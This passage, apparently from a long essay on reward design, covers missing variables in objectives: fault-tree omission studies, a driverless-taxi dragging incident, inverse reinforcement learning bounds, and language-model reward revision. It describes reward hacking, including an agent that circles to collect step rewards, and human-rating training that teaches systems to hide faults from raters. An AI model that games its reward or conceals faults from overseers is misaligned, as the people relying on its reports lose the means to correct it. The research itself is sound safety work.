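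Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". For one of the shortened trees, the researchers removed the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Failures from those causes now belonged under "other", which should have risen to 46.8% but only doubled. The students assigned most of the missing failures, about 30% of all failures, to the three causes still listed. In a second study, people with shortened trees also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

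Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly as the students. Mechanics know what an ignition system is, so their errors can't come from ignorance. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still didn't adjust fully.

People may underestimate what a fault tree leaves out because they reasonably trust an expert's diagram to include the main causes. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate this explanation from two others, that the missing causes don't come to mind and that the branches are ambiguous. For a design team, all three have much the same practical consequence. An engineer who inherits the formula "10 × intact − 0.5 × minutes" will underestimate what is missing whether she trusts her predecessor or doesn't think of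 pedestrians.

A short list could also mislead her when something goes wrong. If complaints rise and the formula has terms only for breakages and delays, she will probably look for the cause in those two.

### Do reward designers do the same?

No one has run the master-list experiment on professional reward designers. The closest evidence, the review of self-driving research by Knox and colleagues, is indirect because a published formula shows which terms a team included but not which others it had considered.

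The designers whose reward functions scored a crash higher than staying parked had remembered collisions, but apparently none of them had compared the two outcomes. The mistake resembles a recall failure in that any of them would presumably have seen the problem at once if a colleague had asked about it.

Bond and colleagues distinguish fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which only help to achieve something else. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers in the review rewarded means objectives, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Whoever wrote that penalty probably wanted calm, safe driving, but the formula penalises lane changes without accounting for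 the pedestrian's safety margin.

Rewarding a habit can be a sensible way to speed up learning, as long as the designer keeps that reward separate from what she wants. Of the ten papers the reviewers studied most closely, eight definitely rewarded habits, and none of the eight described such a separation. Only two acknowledged rewarding habits. One of those, about a car in a racing game, reported that the car didn't take the best line, partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

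Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in these papers. They suggest that trial and error had already removed any, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles to collect reward will change the formula. If so, the faults left in a published reward are mostly ones that didn't cause obviously bad driving during testing.

Their list of eight things that a driving objective should cover could serve as a master list. A designer could write down her own attributes first, then check theirs to see what she had missed. But their list could also have gaps, because someone had to think of each item on it.

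### Why a probability distribution has no room for the unlisted

A designer may try to plan for surprises by using probabilities. Suppose she lists three conditions her robot might meet: dry pavement (70%), wet pavement (25%) and ice (5%). She can score each way of driving in each condition, weight the scores by the probabilities and choose the way of driving with the highest total.

The burglars aren't on her list, so she never asks how the robot should behave if burglars follow it. This is different from giving them a probability of zero, which would mean she had considered them and could explain why she dismissed them.

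The first burglary doesn't fit into the calculation either. Bayes' rule moves probability between entries according to how well each one predicted the evidence, and none of the entries, dry, wet or icy pavement, predicts anything about burglars. The designer has to add a new entry and take some probability away from the old ones, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much.

She could add an entry for "something else", like the last branch of the fault tree, and set aside 5% for surprises, although the mechanics' answers suggest she will set aside too little. She still can't specify how the robot should drive, because she can't compare two routes in a situation she can't describe. At best she can attach a general precaution to the entry, such as stopping or calling an operator. The Lavaland robot's worst-case planning was such a precaution.

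The economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved a more general result in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*. In the standard economic model of knowledge, a person has a list of possible states of the world and knows something if it is true in every state that she hasn't ruled out. The paper requires three things of anyone who is unaware of something, such as our designer and the burglars:

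1. She doesn't know that burglars follow the robot, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
2. She never knows that she is unaware of burglars, since knowing that would mean having burglars in mind.
3. She is also unaware of her own unawareness.

Together these requirements contradict the model, though they sound harmless. Suppose the designer is unaware of burglars. By the third requirement, she is also unaware of that unawareness, so by the first, she doesn't know that she doesn't know about her unawareness. But by the second, "she doesn't know about her unawareness" is true in every state on the list. In the model, she knows whatever is true in all the states she hasn't ruled out, so she must know any statement that is true in every state, including this one. Within the model, then, she can't be unaware of anything.

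Dropping the assumption that a person knows whatever is true in every state doesn't help much. If she still knows everything that follows from what she knows, the same argument shows that being unaware of one thing means she knows nothing.

The theorem applies to one way of modelling people and does not rule out better ones. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2006) uses several lists of states, some more detailed than others, so that a person can reason with a short list while a longer one describes the world. An economist can use this to study a designer who has overlooked burglars, but it can't help the designer discover the omission, because someone must already have thought of burglars to put them on the longer list.

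### Can an agreement cover results instead of situations?

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argue that two parties to a contract may not need to describe future situations as long as they can forecast what those situations will be worth to them. They were replying to economists who attributed gaps in contracts to the difficulty of describing the future.

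Suppose the parcel company pays an engineering firm to improve its robot, and neither can say in advance what the improvement will be. Both expect it to be worth either $10 million or $2 million to the company, with even odds, so they agree on a price for each case. Once the firm has finished, both sides can see the improvement and what it is worth. One side reports the value, the other may dispute the report, and the contract sets penalties that make it in both sides' interest to be honest. The parties do as well as if they had described every possible invention at the start.

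Maskin and Tirole prove this for parties who can commit not to renegotiate, and show that it can also hold with renegotiation if the parties dislike risk. The assumption about forecasting is more troubling, because it is odd to suppose that someone knows the odds of gaining $10 million from events she can't imagine. An insurer with decades of claims can do something similar, since it may know how often delivery vans cause very large losses without listing every way a van can cause one, but nobody has such records for a new kind of robot.

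Designers can still take a useful idea from the argument, which is to score results instead of trying to describe every situation. The company could ask residents each month whether the robots have made their street better or worse, and include their answers in the objective. Burglaries would then lower the score even though the objective has no term for burglary. This is close to Neth's advice to stop when things seem to be getting worse.

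That works only if the residents connect the burglaries with the robots, and a family whose house has been burgled may blame a broken street lamp instead. Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties can see the relevant results, whereas the company would have to find a way to measure them. Replacing an unforeseen contingency with a variable that is hard to measure would still be some progress.

A person working under a contract for results can understand a new situation when she meets it and predict how the other side will value the outcome. A robot trained on past verdicts has no verdicts about burglars until after the first burglaries, when the harm is already done. It also has no money to lose from a false report, so the penalties that keep the parties to a contract honest would not work on it. Scoring results therefore helps mainly with the next revision. How far it helps at the first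 encounter depends on how well the system can predict what people would object to.

### The person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over with her underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before it stopped again, according to the order in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. The woman survived with serious injuries.

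That November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and explained the behaviour in its recall report to the US road safety regulator. After a collision, one part of the software determined the car's response, which in many cases was to pull over out of traffic. That was the wrong response when a pedestrian was lying on the ground in the car's path. In this case the software had also misclassified the collision as a side impact. The recall changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was.

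People at Cruise wrote this rule by hand. Like an incomplete objective, it left out a variable that mattered, in this case whether anyone was under the car, so it did harm by treating the situation like an ordinary crash. The case isn't an example of the runaway optimisation in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the rule wasn't a reward function and no learning system had discovered that dragging someone would raise its score.

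The rule had a good purpose. A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and San Francisco's fire department had complained that stalled driverless taxis got in the way of its engines. Pulling over was also the kind of general precaution a designer might attach to "something else". But general precautions also rest on assumptions about the situation, and this one depended on it being safe to move.

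The sequence of events was odd, and few people would have written down "another driver hits a pedestrian and throws her under our car". Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal it.

But whoever wrote the rule could have provided for this case without foreseeing that sequence, just by asking where the people involved in a collision might be before the car moved again. Fire crews train to free people from under vehicles, and California law requires a driver to stop immediately after a collision that injures someone. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking. Plenty of people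 outside Cruise could have named the situation its rule failed to provide for, and talking to a paramedic might have been enough to identify it.

A rule against moving with someone underneath wouldn't have prevented the injury by itself, because the car also had to detect her. Exponent found that her feet and lower legs were visible in one of the car's side cameras until the final stop, but the software didn't classify or track them. The car could instead stay still after any collision until a person has checked. That wouldn't depend on detecting anyone, but it would block a lane after even minor collisions.

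How foreseeable an event seems depends on how much detail the description includes. Almost every accident is a surprise when described in full, but this one, described only as "someone may be under the car", had happened many times before driverless taxis existed. The burglars are harder to anticipate even in broad terms, because they respond to something the robots have only just made possible, and a paramedic would have had no reason to think of them.

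## What must happen for a round of revision to find a missing variable?

Cruise changed its rule within weeks of an accident that nobody could overlook. Most omissions do their damage more quietly, and a designer can go through many rounds of revision without learning that anything is wrong. For a round to find a missing variable in time to help, five things have to happen:

1. The variable changes while the system is running.
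2. Someone perceives the change and judges it to be bad.
3. Someone traces the harm to the objective.
4. The designer can express the variable as a feature.
5. All of this happens before the harm is irreversible.

The list is a synthesis of research on rewards, contracts and human judgement, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### How each condition can fail alone

Suppose the parcel company runs its street trial in August. Attendants walk behind every robot, the sensors are good, and engineers can change the reward overnight. But the schools are closed, so no robot meets two hundred children leaving school at once, and the team has no occasion to notice that the reward ignores them.

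In September the children return, and they cover their ears when a robot passes because its motor makes a high whine that gets louder with speed. The engineers are all over fifty and can't hear it. A microphone would pick it up, and adding a term for it to the objective would take an afternoon. People can also notice a change and approve of it. An attendant who sees pedestrians step into the gutter to let the robot past may report that the public is friendly.

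Cyclists then complain about near misses at a junction, and the team replaces the robot's camera. The old camera worked, and the robot saw the cyclists. It crossed in front of them because its objective deducts half a point for each minute of waiting and nothing for a near miss. The team knew about the near misses and could have added a term for the distance to the nearest bicycle, but it looked for the fault in the camera instead of the objective.

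A woman writes to say that her father no longer goes out because the robots frighten him. The company believes her and can see that the reward for speed is to blame. But the cameras record only people who are on the pavement, so the robot can't compute any quantity that corresponds to his absence. The company could still slow down every robot or keep them off his street, but these are crude fixes, and it would have no way to measure whether they were enough.

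Finally, a robot clips a frail man's walking stick, and he falls and breaks his hip. Everyone sees it and the cause is obvious, so by evening the reward includes a penalty for passing close to people with sticks. This revision did find the missing variable, but only after the man was hurt.

All five conditions must hold in the same round, so improving one may achieve little. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold in 33% of rounds. Making one certain would raise that only to 41%. Repeating the process helps more. With every condition still at 80%, five rounds would find the variable 86% of the time if the rounds were independent. Often they aren't, because obstacles such as the engineers' poor hearing persist from one round to the next.

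### The best case: a person who objects every time

Suppose instead that someone inspects everything the robot plans to do, objects whenever it would displease her and shows it what she would have done. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how many objections such a machine could need. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's reward from her behaviour.)

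In the paper's set-up, a machine acts for one person in a long series of tasks. Each task has its own reward, which the machine knows. The person also has preferences that apply to every task and that she can't simply write down. For example, a car might earn its reward for parallel parking while boxing in the neighbouring cars. For each task, the machine proposes a way of acting. If the proposal falls short of the best possible by more than a tolerance ε, it counts as one mistake, and she objects and demonstrates the best way to act. Otherwise, she does nothing.

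The robot has to learn one weight per feature, each between −1 and 1. It tracks the region of weights that could still be hers and acts on the weights at the region's centre. With a single feature, such as the number of flower-bed squares crossed, the region starts as the interval from −1 to 1, and its centre is 0. The robot is therefore indifferent to flowers and takes a short cut across a bed. She objects and goes around it. The robot then discards every positive weight, which leaves the interval from −1 to 0 and a new guess of −0.5. Each further mistake halves the interval again.

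With d features, the region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions. Each correction cuts it through the centre, and the machine discards the half whose weights give her choice a smaller advantage over its own than the central weights did. Her true weights can't be in that half, because they score her choice higher by more than ε, while the central weights scored the machine's choice at least as high as hers. The machine then draws the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining half. This lets some discarded weights back in, but the new ellipsoid still has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one.

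The region can't shrink forever, since no cut removes any weights within ε/2 of the true ones. Comparing the largest possible volume with the smallest gives

number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε)

Amin and colleagues summarise this as O(d² log(d/ε)), where the O means "up to a constant factor". The table uses ε = 0.01, on a scale where her private preferences can add or subtract at most 1 point per task.

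| Features (d) | d² ln(d/ε) | Upper bound, with its constant | Least volume removed per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 690 | 1,571 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 3,040 | 6,291 | 2.4% |

A better algorithm might need fewer mistakes, but Amin and colleagues prove that any algorithm can be forced to make a number proportional to d log(1/ε). In the proof, an adversary picks tasks that test one weight at a time and sets each task's reward so that the machine, using the earlier answers, has only an even chance of choosing correctly. The machine gets half of these tasks wrong, and each answer halves the uncertainty about one weight. This lower bound is roughly 33 mistakes for 10 features and 66 for 20. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the upper bound, and the paper leaves a gap of about a factor of d between the two.

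Both bounds are for the worst case. The robot might need far fewer corrections on city streets, where nobody is choosing tasks to make it fail. If it could design its own tasks, it could run a binary search on every weight at once, and seven demonstrations would be enough to find each weight to within 0.01, whatever the number of features. But that requires the freedom to build any world and set any reward in it, which a company can have in a simulator but not on real streets.

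### What the guarantee takes for granted

The bound limits how many mistakes the machine makes, but not how long they take to appear. A machine that faces the same task every day learns almost nothing after the first demonstration, and as Amin and colleagues point out, it doesn't need to, because it can copy what it saw. If the task changes after three years, the machine can still make the remaining mistakes. So a long period without objections doesn't show that the machine has the right weights. The paper guarantees weights accurate to within ε only once no possible task could lead to another mistake.

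The demonstrations are also unusually informative, because the person reveals how often her way of acting would lead to each situation on average. A real supervisor would show only one trip. In the paper's version for single trips, the machine averages a batch of mistakes before each cut. For 10 weights, ε = 0.01 and a 95% guarantee, the formula gives about 3,500 mistakes per batch. This is again a cautious worst-case figure, but it suggests that single-trip corrections carry much less information than the demonstrations in the main theorem.

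A person also has to prevent or put up with each of those mistakes. In the main version of the model, she examines the machine's plan, so she could in principle stop it before it acts. In the single-trip version, she objects after the machine has taken a bad action. A few hundred mistakes might be acceptable to get a courteous robot if each one tramples a flower bed, but not if each one breaks someone's hip.

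Two other assumptions matter more for omissions. One is that the person notices when the machine acts badly. Amin and colleagues argue that bad behaviour the person fails to notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That makes sense in a paper about minimising surprises, but it means the robot could drive past the frightened man's house every day for a year and keep him indoors without being counted as making a mistake.

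The theorem's other assumption is that the d features include everything the person cares about. She may not know how much weight to give flower beds, but the machine must already be able to count them. The theorem therefore covers a designer who has included the right features but given them the wrong weights. It doesn't show that corrections will add a missing feature.

### Corrections that no weights can fit

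Corrections can still reveal that a feature is missing, even though they can't supply it. Suppose the robot represents routes only by how long they take and how many flower beds they cross. On Monday it takes a four-minute route past a crowded bus stop, and its supervisor switches it to a five-minute route. On Tuesday, when the stop is empty, it takes the five-minute route and she switches it to the four-minute one. Neither route crosses any flower beds, so the robot can distinguish them only by time, and no weight on time can explain both corrections. Adding the number of people at the bus stop as a feature resolves the contradiction.

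With the ellipsoid algorithm, a missing feature could show up as too many mistakes. If the robot had 10 features and made its 1,572nd mistake at ε = 0.01, at least one of the theorem's assumptions would have to be false. A designer could detect a problem much sooner by checking whether any single set of weights agrees with all the corrections so far. But people are also inconsistent for other reasons. For example, the supervisor may have been in a hurry or made an error.

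Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, handle this with probabilities. They assume that a person is more likely to guide a robot along a path x if the path has a low cost under her weights θ:

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of x under θ)

β works as it did for Alice's choice of proxy, with 0 meaning that she moves at random. Robots that learn from people usually treat β as a known constant. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with the weights. If some weights explain the person's movements well, β comes out high for those weights. If it comes out low for every set of weights the robot can consider, the person looks random from every point of view, and the likely explanation is that she cares about something the robot can't represent.

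The experimenters tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, over a laptop. The robot's three features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. When they were asked to keep it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low for every set of weights, as a designer would hope.

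When the person started from a different position, the robot did not always detect that a variable was missing. Some paths that kept the coffee away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, and from such a path the robot concluded, with high confidence, that the person was protecting the laptop. This is a serious weakness because the robot learns a wrong objective that happens to fit and gives no warning. Other people took a shorter path close to the laptop, which the robot couldn't explain. With all 12 demonstrations together, its confidence stayed fairly low, though it still favoured the laptop explanation. So varied demonstrations help, but a team that collects all its corrections on one street may never get them.

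A robot can also wrongly signal that a feature is missing. The formula for closeness to the table gave the best score to a path that dropped the cup to table height at once and then slid it along, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore gave an unclear result even though the robot had the right feature, and it needed all 12 demonstrations to identify that feature clearly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

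### Pushing the robot in the right direction

People more often nudge a robot than demonstrate a whole task, so Bobu and colleagues also developed a version for physical pushes. The robot compares the push it felt with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

estimated β ∝ 1 ÷ (|actual push|² − |gentlest push|²)

If someone wants the cup nearer the table, she pushes straight down, and her push is almost equal to the downward push needed to lower the cup that far. If she wants to turn the cup upright, she pushes mostly sideways and lowers it a little by accident. Suppose a downward push of 3 units would have lowered the cup by the same amount. An actual push of 3.1 units then gives a confidence 26 times as high as an actual push of 5 units.

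In a study with 12 new participants, the robot arm began each task with a fault and people corrected it by hand. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, it ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour when it estimated β than when it learned from every push. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants agreed that estimating β caused fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

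That last result is expected, because the robot had learned to ignore pushes it couldn't explain. This stopped it from drawing false conclusions but left the cup tilted. The unexplained pushes are the most valuable ones for revision, since they are evidence of the missing variable. If the robot only discards them, nobody at the company learns that there was anything to explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could also stop and ask for clarification.

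The experimenters also had to calibrate the method on pushes for which they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. They knew this because they had chosen which features to remove. A designer looking for an unknown omission can calibrate on known ones, but she has to hope that the unknown one looks similar.

### Is it better to have too many features?

Designers could try to avoid the problem by giving the machine every feature they can think of. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found that extra features do much less harm than missing ones. They simulated a person who sometimes gives mistaken orders, and a robot that infers her preferences from her orders and may override one that seems mistaken. They compared this robot's performance with that of one that always obeyed.

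A robot with irrelevant features still did better than one that followed every order, and eventually did as well as possible, because it learned to give those features no weight. It also obeyed more often than a robot with exactly the right features. A robot with missing features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than the obedient robot, because it overrode orders that were good for reasons its features didn't capture. These results come from simulations with randomly generated features and a simple model of human error, but the reason for the difference is clear. A robot can learn to ignore a feature it has, but no evidence can make it give weight to a feature missing from its model.

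Milli and colleagues also propose a test. Suppose a robot compares ten routes only by how many minutes they take. A negative weight on minutes makes the fastest route best and a positive weight makes the slowest best, but no weight makes the third-fastest best. If the supervisor orders the third-fastest route, either she has made an error or she cares about something besides minutes. With enough features, some weights will make almost any single order look sensible, so the robot can test for missing features by obeying its first ten orders and checking, for each one separately, whether the weights it would infer from that order would lead it to choose the same action. If the check fails too often, it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were.

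Extra features make a missing one harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a rich set of possible objectives can nearly always find one that fits the corrections. If ten weights can each be positive or negative, some combination will fit any ten corrections (barring coincidences), even if the corrections are pure noise. Some combination will also fit half of all random sets of 20 corrections, but only about one in 1,900 random sets of 40. With 20 weights, the robot can fit half of all random sets of 40. A designer who doubles the number of features is less likely to have left something out, but she needs about twice as many corrections to tell whether she has.

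### When problems stay hidden

All these methods begin when someone objects. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) writes mostly about cases where nobody does. He accepts that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again works well in most technical fields. He thinks that if it also works for advanced AI, humanity will probably survive, so people who want to reduce the danger should focus on the ways it could fail.

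A round of revision can fail because the process being revised hides its own faults. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on her dashboard. The developers fix some errors but stop the software from reporting others, so customers still have problems that she can't see. Wentworth thinks training AI systems on human ratings has the same effect, because it rewards behaviour whose faults the raters overlook. The parcel robot that learned to approach people from behind its flinch camera was a small example. He calls this kind of training uniquely terrible, although he grants that it probably fixes some problems in the short run.

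People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets a design that works perfectly. He never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing the generator doesn't lead him to. An adviser who knows the answer may not help, because the listener may be unable to judge the advice. A medieval lord who sees an enemy preparing gunpowder doesn't know enough to judge whether a warning about explosions is more credible than a story about magic.

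Feedback can also be too slow. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test of the fuel would not have shown how it harmed people. The harm became clear only after decades of widespread use.

These examples show that trial and error can fail, but not how often it does. Wentworth considers the objection that real organisations hide problems all the time without killing everyone. He replies that important problems often come out only after a disaster, and that with twentieth-century technology it was hard for any disaster to wipe out humanity. For a parcel robot, he comes close to conceding that revision works eventually, after some disasters. People did eventually discover the harm from leaded petrol, for example, and stop using it. The argument is much stronger for a system whose first serious failure could leave no chance to revise it.

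Revision also requires that the system let people change it, a condition that is easy to overlook when the example is a parcel robot. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), an essay prompted by Wentworth's, asks whether people could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that accepts it everywhere. Its author still thinks trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and probably fail.

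### When errors can wait

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, describes the opposite situation in *Low stakes alignment*. The stakes are low when no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In that case, nobody has to anticipate every situation. When the world changes, the system behaves badly for a while, learns from the new cases and recovers before doing anything irreversible.

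He makes this precise with three quantities: the largest loss a single decision can cause (ρ), the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from the latest data (k), and the total number of decisions (T). The goal is to lose no more than O(ρk√T) in total compared with a system that shares people's aims. The average loss per decision is then about ρk/√T, which falls as the system gains experience.

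Suppose a trip by a parcel robot can do at most 1 point of damage. Ignoring the constant factor, if the fleet retrains every 100 trips, its average loss over a million trips is at most 0.1 points per trip. If it retrains every 1,000 trips, the bound is 1 point, which guarantees nothing because no trip can do more damage than that. The fleet would need 100 million trips to bring the bound back to 0.1, so retraining ten times as often lowers the bound as much as making a hundred times as many trips. The bound doesn't help with harms as severe as a broken hip. If one trip can do 10,000 points of damage, the fleet would need far more trips than a company could ever run before the bound became useful.

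Mathematicians can prove bounds of this form only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, and says that the experiments he knows of broadly agree. His argument also assumes that the system trains on a perfect objective, which matters more to anyone worried about omissions. He assumes this deliberately, to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of avoiding sudden catastrophes. Low stakes give people time to retrain the robots, but retraining them every night will only make them better at ignoring frightened pedestrians if the objective has no term for those pedestrians.

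Wentworth and Christiano disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Wentworth supports his case with a long quotation in which Christiano distinguishes helping Bob work out whether to vote for Alice from persuading him to, which anyone can learn by trial and error. They differ mainly over where to start. Christiano prefers to solve a well-defined part of the problem first, while Wentworth wants people to work on the cases where trial and error fails.

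Christiano also says that low stakes don't make a situation safe. If people can't understand what an AI system is doing, things can get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". The man who stopped going out was in this kind of situation. No single robot that passed his house did him much harm, and the company could have changed the reward any night, but it wouldn't have known it needed to if his daughter hadn't written.

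## Can designers search for missing variables before a failure shows them?

The parcel company could have searched for problems like this one instead of waiting for a letter, and researchers have automated several kinds of search. Most of these methods need someone to choose a measure of success first, so they are better at correcting a reward than at finding variables it leaves out.

### Asking about the most informative situation

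In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, Jerry He and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, build on inverse reward design, which makes a robot cautious wherever its designer's tests didn't settle what she wants. Their program puts the unsettled question to the designer while she is still developing the robot. It works in rounds:

1. The designer writes a reward that produces good behaviour in a few starting environments.
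2. The program treats her reward as evidence about her true weights, using the same formula as for Alice, and keeps 500 guesses at what those weights might be.
3. It draws 64 environments at random from a large pool and works out how much her next reward would narrow down the guesses in each one.
4. It shows her the most informative environment. She revises her reward, the program updates its guesses, and the next round begins.

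The program scores an environment by its information gain:

gain = H(guesses now) − expected H(guesses after she answers)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An observer who gives even odds on whether Alice minds grass has 1 bit of uncertainty. On the map where the short cut crossed grass, she would write the grass-penalising proxy with probability 88% if she minded and 27% if she didn't, so her answer would remove about 0.3 bits of his uncertainty on average. On a map without grass, her answer would remove none. The program would therefore choose the map with the short cut.

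The researchers simplify the calculation by assuming that the designer will reply with exactly her true weights and by looking only one question ahead. Each proposal still takes about four minutes because the program has to plan 32,000 drives, one for every guess in every candidate environment.

They tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones on it. The car's reward has six features: speed, steering and acceleration effort, lane position, and distance from other cars, from cones and from the edge of the road. The pool holds about 274,000 arrangements of the cars and cones. A separate set of 91,000 arrangements, in which the other cars tend to start closer, represents deployment.

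Simulated designers with known true weights went through nine rounds. Environments chosen to be informative led to significantly better rewards than environments chosen at random or for crowding. Some of the most useful ones looked easy, such as a fairly empty road with two other cars where the current reward made the car crash. Crowded roads often exposed nothing new, probably because earlier rounds had already dealt with crowding.

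The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing environments. They compared the results by counting violations of seven rules, including rules against collisions, leaving the road and uncomfortable acceleration. The informative environments again did best, averaging the fewest violations, though the paper shows the difference only in a plot.

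The experts also noticed bad driving that broke none of the seven rules. In several of the environments they rated worst, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. Tailgating would also break none of the rules. So the search can show a designer behaviour that nobody wrote a test for, and she may recognise at once that it is wrong.

The designer could fix a near miss by changing a weight, because the reward already had a feature for distance from other cars. The method assumes that some weighting of the available features produces the right behaviour everywhere. If she decides she needs a seventh feature, the program can add it and reinterpret all her earlier rewards, but it never picks an environment to check for missing features. If the parcel robot's reward had features only for minutes and flower beds, the program would show its designer streets where a short cut crosses a flower bed. That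 designer would see frightened pedestrians only if they happened to be on those streets.

According to the paper, the method works best when the pool includes every situation the robot will meet, and a very different deployment could bring failures nobody anticipated. The driving experiments met this condition fairly well, since both sets of roads contained the same kinds of car and cone. Sampling can still miss a rare situation that is in the pool. If the situation occurs in one environment out of 10,000, nine draws of 64 environments have only about a 6% chance of including it.

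### Letting a language model revise the reward

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat the revision as debugging and have a language model do it. In DoorKey, one of their tasks, an agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The environment rewards only reaching the goal, so an agent that explores at random almost never gets a reward.

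| Reward used in training | Success rate on DoorKey |
|---|---|
| The environment's own reward | 2.3% |
| Bonuses written by a language model in one attempt | 58.3% |
| The same, with up to three revisions | 97.6% |

One of the faulty rewards gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. To catch such faults, the program trains an agent for 500 attempts, then compares its average reward with its success rate. If the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, the program sends the language model a warning that the agent is exploiting the reward.

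Part of the improvement came from general advice. When the researchers gave the language model only the numbers and asked for a better reward, success averaged 68.6%. When they added a standing list of common failures, but no diagnosis of the latest run, it averaged 87.6%. The full method scored 10 points higher than that, but the difference could be chance. The list probably works like the reminders that help people name more of their objectives, and someone had to know those failures to write it.

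In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the model that list from the start. They tested three language models on two tasks and, after correcting for multiple comparisons, found no statistically significant change after revision in any of the six cases. Each comparison had only ten pairs of runs, so revision may still help in some of these cases.

The DoorKey environment already defined success as reaching the goal before anyone wrote a bonus. The rise to 97.6% therefore shows that revision can produce a better reward for a known objective, but no one discovered an additional objective in the process.

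The diagnosis also depends on that known goal. Two simulated running tasks had no success criterion, so the program recorded every attempt as a failure. Because the rewards were high, it warned of exploitation in every round, and the language model removed useful terms in response. When the researchers replaced the check with one based on whether rewards were rising or falling, the false warnings stopped, but revision still gave no reliable improvement over a single attempt.

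A designer who has left out a variable is in a similar position, because she has no separate score that goes down when the robot frightens someone.

### What a benchmark of revision methods measures

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. In most of the methods, a language model writes eight rewards in each of five rounds, and the program trains a robot on each reward. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for every method, so differences in the methods' results don't come from different models.

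The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the robot that earned the most reward during training, even if it wasn't the last
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by how often the robot completed the task
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

Five simple changes to an existing method raised the average success rate on four difficult manipulation tasks by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 11 to 32). The changes included keeping the robot's best version and replacing the current reward only when another beat it.

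These gains, too, are measured by a score fixed in advance. Some of the methods have no access to that score and instead use a vision-language model to evaluate video of the robot, but the model relies on a task description that someone has already written.

The benchmark offers more direct evidence about whether revision recovers missing terms. For four methods on ten manipulation tasks, the researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reward function supplied with the task. A distance of 0 means that both favour the same behaviour, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. Over five rounds, the distance shrank significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and grew significantly in ten. The trained robots improved, but the rewards didn't converge on the supplied function.

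The language model may still have added an important term in some cases. Two different formulas can produce equally good behaviour, and most of the rewards were already fairly close, at about 0.2, after one round. The researchers also measured distance only in situations that a competent robot encounters, so a new penalty for some rare accident might not have affected the measurement. But if revision regularly recovered terms the first draft left out, the distance would probably have shrunk more often.

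Some published methods let people raise concerns that the task description leaves out. In the original version of REvolve, one of the strongest methods in the comparison, people watch videos of the trained robots, choose the better ones and write criticisms for the language model to use. A viewer could complain that a care robot presses too hard even if the task description doesn't mention force. The benchmark ran an automated version that replaces these people with the task's score. This makes a fair comparison much cheaper, but it removes the input most likely to reveal an omission.

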